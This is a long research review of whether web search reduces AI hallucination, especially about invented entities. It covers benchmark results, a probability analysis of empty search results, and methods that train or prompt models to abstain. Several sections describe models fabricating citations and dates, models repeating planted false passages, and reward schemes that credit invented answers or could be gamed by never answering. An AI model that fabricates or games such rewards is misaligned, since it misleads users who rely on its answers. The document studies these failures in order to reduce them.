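Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested whether turning search on reduces fabrication in conversations about law, academic research, medical guidelines and computer programming. Each conversation began with one of 950 prepared questions, and a second model then asked two follow-up questions. In every subject except programming, the model being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the source and, where possible, read its full text. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference failed verification or the source did not fully support the claim.

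For programming, the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and counted the whole response as a hallucination if it contained even one. The table shows the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
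|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered the fabrication rate in six of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming, are small enough to be due to chance.

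For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, the share of references that failed verification fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Not all of the failed references were to imaginary papers, because under the judge's strict rules a real paper cited with the wrong year could also fail. Search gives the model real titles and authors to copy, which reduces the need to make them up.

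Search was less effective at making the claims match their sources. The share of claims that the cited source did not fully support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers think search helped less here partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may therefore have described a paper's details from little more than its title and summary.

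The remaining errors were also different. With search on, about three-quarters of Claude's failed claims about research, and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's, cited a reference that had passed verification. A reader who checked only whether the paper existed would have missed these errors. The legal tool made a similar error when it attributed *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, to a fictional judge.

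### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test that directly compared invented things with obscure real ones. It had 350 short questions, with 50 in each category. One question asked for the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an artwork attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. Neither the mountain nor the artwork exists. The obscure real items included *Surface 6*, a painting by Abir Karmakar, and research papers with fewer than 50 citations.

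Models had more trouble with the obscure real artworks and papers than with the invented ones, on which they abstained more often. The researchers suggest that an obscure title leaves just enough of a trace in a model's training to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves no consistent trace.

The paper does not state whether the models could search during this test. Its explanation is entirely about training data, so search was probably off. If so, the result suggests that search would help more with obscure real things than with invented ones. It can supply facts about *Surface 6* that a model would otherwise guess. A model that already abstains on Mount Everbriar gains nothing from searching, and it could be misled if the results include a mountain with a similar name.

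That conclusion depends on how often the model already abstains. Some models in PhantomBench fabricated answers to most questions about what invented names meant, so they have a lot of room to improve.

### Error rates with browsing on and off

Developers' own tests also show large benefits from search when the question is about something obscure but real. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions meant to be hard to answer from memory. In OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking without web access answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and presumably declined the rest. With web search, according to Fan and colleagues, it can reach 95.1% correct, which leaves at most 4.9% wrong, about an eighth of the rate without search. The two figures may come from runs with different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

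Search helps less on better-known subjects. OpenAI also asked the GPT-5 models for long answers about people, places and broad concepts, and had another model check each factual claim. OpenAI reports that with browsing on, 0.7% to 1.0% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false, depending on the set of questions. Fan and colleagues note that even without browsing, the GPT-5 models' error rate could be as low as about 1% on the two sets that aren't biographies. The subjects were so well documented that the models had learned most of the facts in training.

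OpenAI measured errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. GPT-5 Thinking made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. Because both models could browse, the comparison doesn't show how much of either model's accuracy came from browsing.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives later figures for GPT-5.2. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's account of them, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower rate with browsing on. Aigazine, a news site, reports that 5.8% of the model's responses contained a major error. That is probably the figure with browsing on, which would mean browsing cut the rate by almost half.

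The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and it did not compare browsing on and off. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

None of these tests was designed to measure what happens with invented names. Some ChatGPT users presumably ask about things that don't exist, but such questions are probably a small share of the total, so an average over all conversations would barely reflect them.

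### Real events with a false detail

Search also helps a great deal with news too recent for a model to have learned about in training. Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots their English-language questions with search on and off. The chatbots got 89% to 97% right with search, compared with 51% to 61% without it. Each question had five options, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

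The researchers then altered some of the news questions so that each contained a false detail, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". They tested four chatbots on 100 of these questions with search on. The chatbots scored between 19% and 70%, down from between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail (%) | Gave a correct final answer (%) |
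|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

One altered question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who was in the group of six survivors. One option, "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", was how the BBC had described the nine people who died. A chatbot that found the article and picked the option with matching words would have been wrong because it confused the two groups, even though it made nothing up.

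These results can't show that search makes chatbots gullible, although people have taken them as a sign that it does. The main results include no run of the altered questions with search off, so GPT-5 might have done better without search, or even worse. Suzgun and colleagues describe a correct final answer as one in which the model abstains, though they also write about chatbots recovering the true facts. If abstaining was always correct, a chatbot that had never heard of the avalanche could have scored 100% by choosing "Insufficient information" every time.

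The multiple-choice format may also make some chatbots look worse than they would in a conversation. Claude noticed the false detail in 78% of the questions but gave a correct final answer to only 46%. In an ordinary reply, it might have told the user about the mistake. But users don't ordinarily offer the assistant a way to decline, which should make the altered questions harder in conversation. The researchers describe the test as suggestive because it was small, only in English and built around one way of altering questions.

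The study does help explain where errors come from when search is on. The researchers classified 1,497 errors on the unaltered questions across all six languages. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant content, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. Only 4.5% came from attaching a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. Better retrieval could have fixed most of these errors because all the questions had answers, but there is no correct page to retrieve for an invented name.

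### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies use different questions and count different things as errors. Suppose a user asks when Storyhouse opened, and an assistant replies that it found no such bookstore in Hong Kong but that a similarly named shop in another city opened in 1998. The page it cites gives a different year. Xie and colleagues would probably count this reply as a successful abstention because it rejects the question's premise. Fan and colleagues would count the 1998 date as a hallucination because the source does not support it.

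The mix of questions matters even more. If search makes a model answer more readily, the extra answers will usually be right when there is an answer to find, but they can only be mistakes when there is none. Search can therefore reduce errors overall while increasing them on questions about things that don't exist.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, 900 about obscure real things and 100 about invented ones. The error rates for the real things are roughly GPT-5 Thinking's on SimpleQA, and those for the invented things are hypothetical.

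| | Wrong answers about real things | Fabrications about invented things | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 360 (40%) | 30 (30%) | 390 |
| Search | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 85 |

The total falls by more than three-quarters, so the developer could truthfully report a large improvement, even though users who ask about invented things receive a third more fabrications than before. If the numbers in the middle column fell instead, the total would look much the same. A lower overall hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a system fabricates less about nonexistent entities.

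Jung and Gonen's impression that search helps can be correct even though Xie and colleagues measured a fall in abstention. A search for an invented word like "entermolecule" may well find no matches, which gives the model a strong reason to doubt that the word is real. Searches for "Atlantis" or "dragon" return many pages, and some of them seem to contain an answer. Most invented names probably fall between these cases, as Storyhouse does.

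## What an empty search result shows about whether something exists

If no page mentions Storyhouse, the imaginary Hong Kong bookstore, an assistant can truthfully report that it found nothing. But the user probably wants to know whether the shop exists. An empty result is evidence that it doesn't, though the strength of that evidence varies greatly from one name to another.

### A formula for empty results

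Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the thing does not exist, and r the probability that the search would find it if it did. Assume for now that a search for a nonexistent thing always returns no results.

An empty result can then come about in two ways. Either the thing does not exist, which has probability p, or it exists and the search missed it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The probability of nonexistence after an empty result is p divided by the sum of the two:

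P(nonexistent given empty) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

The table applies this to a supposed film star, whom a search would almost certainly find if they existed, and a village shop, which might exist without having a web page. The values of p and r are illustrative.

| Subject | Where the user got the name | p | r | P(nonexistent given empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film star | A half-remembered conversation | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
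| Village shop | A half-remembered conversation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| Film star | A cinema's printed programme | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Village shop | A till receipt | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

An empty search result is strong evidence that a supposed film star doesn't exist but weak evidence that a village shop doesn't, because a search is much more likely to find a real film star. If r is the chance that a search would find the thing if it existed, an empty result multiplies the odds of nonexistence by 1/(1 − r). That is 20 for a film star with an r of 0.95 and about 1.4 for a shop with an r of 0.3.

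Strong evidence can still leave a lot of doubt. In the third row, the odds start at 1 to 19, so multiplying them by 20 makes them roughly even. An assistant that told every such user "this actor does not exist" would be wrong about half the time. If the search tool is broken, r is zero and the formula returns p, because a search that could not have found anything provides no evidence.

By the formula, an empty result raises the probability of nonexistence whenever r is above zero, unless p was already 0 or 1. This contradicts the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, if the saying is taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying in a 2009 paper, mainly through the example of missing fossils and what they show about common ancestry. He measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under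 one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. For an empty search, that ratio is 1/(1 − r), so when r is small, the ratio is close to 1 and the saying is nearly right.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts as evidence of absence only when people strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, but they still argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because arguing this way gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. By analogy, an assistant that finds nothing about a village shop could check whether the shop has changed its name or the village has its own directory.

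### Where p and r come from

The best data on failed lookups come from academic references, because researchers have gone back to check many of them by hand.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked for invented references in published papers on computing education. They found 239 cited titles with no match in two large databases. They checked these by hand, along with 225 references whose listed authors looked wrong, and confirmed 30 of the 464 as fabricated. Even if all 30 came from the unmatched titles, only about one in eight of those titles would be confirmed fabrications. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted only references with provably false details.

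The proportions were very different when language models supplied the references. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes an audit of 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. The audit classed 79% of GPT-5.1's titles and 97% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's as hallucinated, a category that included some real works cited under inaccurate titles. The two studies used different databases and definitions, but much of the gap probably comes from how many of the references were real to begin with. Most references in published papers are to real works, so when a lookup fails, it usually means that the database missed the work.

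In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues separate the two explanations by tracking the share of references they could not match over time. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. Before chatbots, p was close to zero, so the share was roughly 1 − r, the rate at which lookups miss real works. The researchers treat the excess over that baseline since then as an estimate of hallucinated references. If the share had risen from 1% to 1.5%, for example, about a third of the unmatched references would be fabricated, though the calculation could not identify which ones.

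Software that checks references can wrongly flag real ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 71 real references and 33 problematic ones, some of which were real works with wrong details. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references, partly because the tools misread PDFs and partly because their databases had gaps. One tool, HalRef, flagged 75% of the real references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish the two in this small test.

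Nobody can look up r for an ordinary web search, so an assistant has to estimate it from the kind of thing it is searching for. The estimate should be lower for rare terms and languages other than English, both of which Jung and Gonen warn about, and for older things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A shop that closed in 2015 may have had a website that has since disappeared.

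### Why searching again adds less than it seems to

If three searches each have a 30% chance of finding a real shop and they fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 66% (1 − 0.7³). If the shop was initially as likely to exist as not, one empty result would raise the probability that it doesn't exist from 0.5 to 0.59, and three would raise it to 0.74.

However, three rewordings of a query on the same search engine tend to fail together, because none of them can succeed if the engine has no page about the shop. If the searches always succeed or fail together, the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 0.59.

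The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much the interpretation of an empty search result can matter. The plane carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have emitted sound underwater. Ships listened for a month and heard neither. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they later worked out what that silence meant.

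The team estimated that each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range. The chance of detecting at least one was 92% if the beacons failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The team gave the second possibility three-quarters of the weight, which produced an estimate of 77%. They therefore reduced the probability that the wreck was in the area the ships had covered, but did not rule the area out.

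In 2011, searchers found the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in an area that had already been searched. A recovered beacon gave no signal even with a charged battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out areas already searched.

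The final search succeeded with sonar, which did not depend on the beacons. Similarly, an assistant gains more from trying a different kind of source, such as a business register or a map, than from rewording the same query.

### Near matches and planted pages

The formula assumes that a search for a nonexistent thing always comes back empty. In practice, the search often returns near matches, and the assistant has to decide whether to treat the result as empty. An assistant that is too strict lowers r, for example by dismissing a page about the right shop because the address has changed.

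A similarity cut-off cannot reliably decide whether a search result is the thing being searched for, but comparing details can help. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which looks for invented references in conference papers, did not count a similar paper as the cited one if at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, failed to match any reliable source. It also treated a reference as invented if the search returned only the paper that cited it. An assistant could apply the same rule when a search for a shop called Storyhouse returns only a user's forum post asking about it, because the post contains the name but is no evidence that the shop exists.

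Planted pages can make an invented name look real. Suppose that half of 1,000 names are invented, a tenth of the invented names have a convincing false page, and a search finds 30% of the real names. The search would return seemingly good pages for 150 real names and 50 invented ones, so a quarter of the names that appear confirmed would be inventions. The false pages would have little effect on what an empty result shows, lowering the probability of nonexistence only from 0.59 to 0.56.

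### When a missing record means "no"

In some databases, a missing entry is enough to conclude that something does not exist. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, Reiter concludes that it does not. Under this rule, which he named the closed-world assumption, a statement that does not follow from the database is treated as false, whereas under the open-world assumption it remains unknown.

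The closed-world assumption saves a lot of work, because without it an airline would have to list every pair of cities that each flight does not connect. But Reiter warns that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". It can also produce contradictions. If a database records that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2 but not which, the data doesn't prove that it leaves from either one, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record.

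A complete register meets Reiter's condition. If the law requires every company in a country to register, and the register is up to date, a missing name means no company with that name is registered there. An unregistered business or a company in another country could still use the name. The open web doesn't meet the condition for anything, because nobody has to publish a page about every shop, person or event.

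Language models often treat a failure to find information about something as evidence that it does not exist or did not happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system was asked how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved documents had information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising. The system answered that the company "did not raise any funds" that month, when it should have said that it could not answer.

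The model, Llama 3 8B, had instructions to say "I don't know!" when it didn't know. It may have failed to because it treated the missing record as an answer. An automatic classifier put only 6 of the system's 832 wrong answers in this category, but its error labels matched human labels only about 40% of the time.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake in *When Absence Is Evidence*. In one example, a model must say whether any paper at a conference had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title, given a list of titles that don't contain it. The correct answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it shows only the top 20 search results or covers only the main track.

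Three fairly small models were tested on 5,000 artificial examples, half of them with complete evidence. Without special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the evidence was incomplete. They did worst when the text only implied that a list was partial, answering correctly at most a quarter of the time. They made the opposite error, answering "unknown" when the evidence was complete, in 1% to 22% of cases.

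Search results usually come without a notice that they are incomplete, so a model that treats them as complete unless told otherwise could easily deny that a real village shop exists.

Automated fact-checkers can also mistake missing evidence for evidence against a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives its AI checker a strict rule, with three worked examples, that evidence cannot refute a claim about something it never mentions. Without the rule, a simple checker makes this mistake and counts too many claims as false. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in one fact-checking contest, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient evidence or on those with conflicting evidence.

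### What a good report of absence contains

A good report of absence starts with what the assistant searched, including the exact name it typed and the kinds of sources it covered. Models may need help describing that coverage. When Min and colleagues asked models to write down the scope of the question and of the evidence before deciding, the first error in 45% to 72% of the wrong responses was in describing what the evidence covered.

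The report should mention what the search found instead, such as a similarly named shop, and keep facts about that separate from facts about the thing the user asked about. It should also explain how far the user can trust the result, which mostly means explaining r, because the user often knows more about p. For example, someone with a receipt from the shop has good reason to believe it exists, whatever the search returned.

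When a search finds nothing, the assistant should suggest what would settle the matter. An official register could show whether a company exists, and a web archive can show whether the page behind a dead link ever existed. If the assistant can make the check itself, it should do so before answering. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes a model that received a table with one crucial value missing. The model was told that missing meant unknown and that it could look the value up, but it gave a definite answer without looking.

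For the supposed film star, where r is high, a good report might read:

> "I searched the web and two film databases for an actor called Corin Vashmere and found no credits, interviews or news stories. The closest match was a stage director with a similar surname. A star of several major films would almost certainly appear in these sources, so the name is probably wrong or invented. If you remember one of the films, I can check its cast list."

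For the village shop, where r is low, the report should be much more cautious:

> "I searched the web for a shop called Tansy's Stores in your village and found a page about the village but nothing about the shop. Many small shops have no website, so it may well exist. A local business directory or the parish council could probably confirm it."

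## Methods that make systems report absence

A developer who wants an assistant to report absence can change the model's instructions, the search tool, the steps before the answer, or the model's training. With any of these changes, a system that declines more often will also withhold some correct answers about real things.

Most of the studies below tested their methods on ordinary questions after removing the documents that contained the answers, and none tested them on invented names. Removing the documents imitates an empty search result fairly well, but a model may still give the correct answer from its training, which is impossible for an invented name.

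### Telling the model that it may decline

The simplest method is to add a few lines of instructions to the prompt. Xie and colleagues, who found that search made models abstain less often on unanswerable questions, tested three versions on six models with search on. The first told the model it could decline if a question had no answer, the second gave examples of good abstentions, and the third required the model to assess whether the question was answerable before replying.

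| Instructions | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Answerable questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2 | 71.4 |
| Permission to abstain | 60.2 | 69.9 |
| Examples of abstention | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| Self-assessment | 61.5 | 69.9 |

Half the questions in this test were unanswerable, so the gain of 10 to 13 points on those questions outweighed the loss of less than two points on the others. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the same rates applied, the examples would prevent about 13 bad answers and lose about 16 good ones. That may still be worthwhile if a fabrication does more harm than a missing answer.

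Results also differed widely between models. Permission to abstain raised Qwen3-235B Instruct's abstention rate from 52.5% to 68.8% without reducing its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's abstention rate rose by about as much, but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. o4-mini's abstention rate rose by only 3.3 points. Even with examples, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), a similar instruction worked much better, except when one of the retrieved passages was false. The study tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) and gave them five passages with each question. When none of the passages contained the answer, models told to abstain if information was insufficient answered at most 1% of the time.

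Setiawan then replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one. For example, where the original passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, the altered version named Anne Archer. With the altered passage among the five, the models answered 41.6% of the time on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Having the models reason step by step about whether they had enough information reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%.

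The instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage can satisfy that check. The standard is also harsh, because none of the other four passages contradicted the false one, so the model could have recognized it as false only from memory. A model would face the same problem with a planted page about Storyhouse, the imaginary Hong Kong bookstore.

The result for missing answers is more encouraging. Setiawan told the models to use only the passages and to fill in a form that included a choice between "answer" and "abstain". Xie and colleagues let their models answer from memory, and many of the questions they used were ambiguous rather than unanswerable. Restricting a model to its documents and making it choose explicitly whether to answer may therefore work well when a search for an invented name returns only irrelevant pages.

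Even when the passages contained the answer, the share of questions that the models answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3% with the instruction. Across 3,000 trials, the instruction removed 378 answers, of which 45.8% (about 173) had been correct.

### Making a failed search visible

Embedding search returns the closest pages even when none is relevant, so a model may not detect that its search has failed. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogicalRAG, a system that makes failure easier to detect. The model writes queries with AND, OR, NOT and quotation marks, and the tool returns only pages that meet those conditions, ranked by BM25.

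A query for "Storyhouse" AND "Hong Kong" returns nothing if no page contains both. The model can then drop "Storyhouse" and find a guide to Hong Kong's bookstores, but its queries show that it got results only after dropping the name.

Zeng and colleagues compared LogicalRAG with a hybrid tool that combines word matching and embeddings. Qwen3.5-Plus used both tools and could search up to eight times per question. The researchers took 400 questions from each of three tests and deleted the passages that supported the answers. The figures are percentages of replies.

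| Test | Refused, hybrid | Refused, LogicalRAG | Hallucinated, hybrid | Hallucinated, LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3 | 94.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 73.3 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| MuSiQue | 72.8 | 80.8 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 82.8 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

The remaining replies were correct despite the deletions, probably because the model remembered the answers.

LogicalRAG cut hallucinations by about a third. Zeng and colleagues think this is because repeated failed searches with explicit word conditions are a clearer sign that the evidence is missing. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. When they removed the logical operators, they reported only the effect on accuracy for answerable questions.

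How many correct answers LogicalRAG lost relative to the hybrid depended on the collection. On a large collection of Wikipedia pages, the two tools were nearly tied, at 71.7% for LogicalRAG and 71.6% for the hybrid. On smaller collections, LogicalRAG scored 78.4% and the hybrid 80.7%. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored about three points lower with LogicalRAG on the large collection, perhaps because it wrote poorer queries.

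The benefit could well be larger for invented names. The names in these questions were real, so an exact search could still find other pages about them, whereas a search for "Storyhouse" would find none. But exact matching also misses real names that are spelled differently, so the assistant should try variants such as "Story House" before reporting that it found nothing.

Xie and colleagues changed the collection instead of the search tool, adding ten artificial documents for every question, each indicating that the question had no answer. The average abstention rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, although models had nearly always abstained when every retrieved document was of this kind. Accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.9%.

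The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Many of the added documents may have ranked too low in the search results to reach the model, and those that did reach it may have been outnumbered by ordinary passages that seemed to support an answer.

Nobody could write such documents in advance for every name a user might invent, but a search tool could attach a notice to its results, such as "No page contains the word 'Storyhouse'". The notice would reach the model every time because it would not be ranked against other results. None of these studies tried such a notice.

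### Checking whether any page is about the named thing

Another option is to add a step between the search and the answer that checks whether each retrieved page is about the thing named and described in the user's question.

Suppose a user asks when Storyhouse opened, and the search returns the three pages below. Story House, the near match, is also made up for this example.

| Page | Name | Kind of thing | Place | Verdict |
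|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to Hong Kong's bookstores | Missing | Bookstores | Hong Kong | Not about Storyhouse |
| Website of Story House, opened in 1998 | Similar | Bookstore | Singapore | A different shop |
| Short story that mentions Storyhouse | Same | Bookstore | Hong Kong | Accepted |

If the search had returned only the guide and the website, the step would have found no page about Storyhouse. The system could then report this to the model and pass on the website, labelled as a page about another shop. The date 1998 would still be in the model's input, but the model would have less reason to give it as Storyhouse's opening date, and could ask whether the user meant Story House.

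The check accepts the short story because the shop in it matches on name, kind and place, even though the shop is fictional. To reject the story, the system would also have to determine whether the page describes something real.

A strict check can wrongly reject something that exists. For example, a shop's website might give its address as Kowloon without mentioning Hong Kong, and the check could reject the shop for being in the wrong place. A third verdict, "cannot tell", would let the system search again before deciding.

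Researchers have built similar checks for other purposes. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) adds short descriptions that make documents easier to find. A model checks whether a name in a document refers to exactly the same concept as a Wikipedia passage, and leaves the name alone if the match is uncertain. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web for each name, date and citation in a model's reply and labels it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. A real name counts as supported only if it is also correct in its context.

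*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also checks the reply rather than the question. It compares each name, number and noun phrase with the retrieved text, and one of its scores measures how closely the wording matches. "Storyhouse opened in 1998" might score highly here, because the website contains "1998" and a name that differs from "Storyhouse" only by a space.

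No published study seems to measure how often checking the name in the question prevents fabrication. The most similar checks that have been measured are Setiawan's, which compare the retrieved passages with the model's memory.

In these checks, the model answers the question once with the passages and once from memory. If it declines to answer from memory, or rates its confidence in that answer below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer based on the passages. Otherwise, one version abstains if the two answers differ, and the other abstains if a separate model judges that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

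| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage (%) | Withheld answers that the model had right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 41.6 | 0 (by definition) |
| Comparing the two answers | 13.3 | 49.8 |
| Checking passages for contradictions | 14.0 | 31.0 |

Both checks blocked about two-thirds of the bad answers, but also between a third and a half of the good ones. Setiawan presents them as diagnostic tools, not as methods for real products.

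They would be even less suitable for invented names. A model with no memory of Storyhouse declines to answer without passages, so the system keeps whatever answer the passages suggest, including a date from a planted page. The check protects the user only if the model confidently invents a different date from memory, so a better-behaved model would leave the user less protected.

### When a guess is worth making

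The way a test scores answers determines when guessing pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > k / (k + 1)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. The threshold rises to 0.5 when k = 1, 0.8 when k = 4, and 0.9 when k = 9. If a model's confidence in an opening date is 30%, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points with no penalty, but −2.5 points when k = 4.

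Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests this way and stating the threshold in the instructions. For a threshold t, they set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers. But nine of the ten popular language model tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

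They argue that stating the threshold makes the grading fair to both cautious and bold models. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score better at some values of k and a bold one at others, whereas a model that can adjust to a stated threshold may do best at all of them. Their paper does not measure how much this proposal would reduce fabrication.

Tests that include invented names could go further and give a point for correctly reporting absence. Let q be the probability that the thing does not exist. Abstaining then has an expected score of q instead of 0, so answering pays only when

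p > (k + q) / (k + 1)

If k is 4 and the model assigns a 50% probability to Storyhouse being invented, the threshold is 90%. No answer can reach it, because an opening date cannot be more than 50% likely to be right if the shop is only 50% likely to exist.

The rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that mistakes Storyhouse for the shop in Singapore may be 95% sure that the answer is 1998, and would give that answer at any of these thresholds.

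### Two ways to reward abstention

Developers can use similar scoring to train a model with reinforcement learning. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model in stages for judging whether its documents are sufficient.

A reply in the required format earns half a point, and correctly judging whether the documents contain enough evidence earns another point. If they do, the model can earn more by quoting the right evidence and answering correctly. If they don't, it should include a disclaimer, and any answer it adds from memory earns nothing. Since a good answer can earn more than a correct disclaimer, the scoring still favours answering when the model is unsure.

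Zhao and colleagues replaced the supporting passages in half of the training examples with related ones, so the model could not learn to disclaim only when the documents were obviously off topic.

The effect of training depended on how the model behaved before it. On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 42.2% to 74.9% on unanswerable questions and fell from 78.8% to 74.3% on answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B changed in the opposite direction on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Before training, it was extremely cautious, handling 89.2% of unanswerable questions correctly but only 27.4% of answerable ones. After training, the rates were 44.6% and 88.9%.

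GRACE could also allow fabrication. The desired reply to an unanswerable question is a disclaimer followed by the model's best attempt from memory. That may help a user who asks about a real film or scientist. But when asked about Storyhouse, the model might reply that the documents don't give a date but the shop opened in 2011, and the test would count that as a success.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). During training, a second model compares each reply with relevant web pages. The reply scores 0 if the pages contradict any part of it and 1 otherwise. A reply of "I don't know" scores 1 because the pages can't contradict it.

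The model could get a perfect score by never answering. To discourage this, the training also penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which included answering many questions correctly. When this penalty was too weak, the model began to give very short, uninformative replies.

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B without search, using the web pages only for training. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and the trained model abstained on 27.5%.

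Judging by the published rates, the drop in correct answers was fairly small, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. The model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

However, Binary RAR can miss fabrications about invented names. No page about Storyhouse exists, so no page contradicts the claim that it opened in 2011, and the invented date would score 1, the same as "I don't know". Chen and colleagues also discarded any training question for which they had fewer than three web pages, because that is often too little evidence to verify a reply. This is sensible for checking facts, but it probably removed many of the cases most like a search for an invented name. The model may still have learned to decline in general when it is unsure, which would help with such names.

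### Training models that search

Training a model to search can make it worse at abstaining. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, rewarding it only for correct answers. Before training, it abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the rate had fallen to between 3% and 14%.

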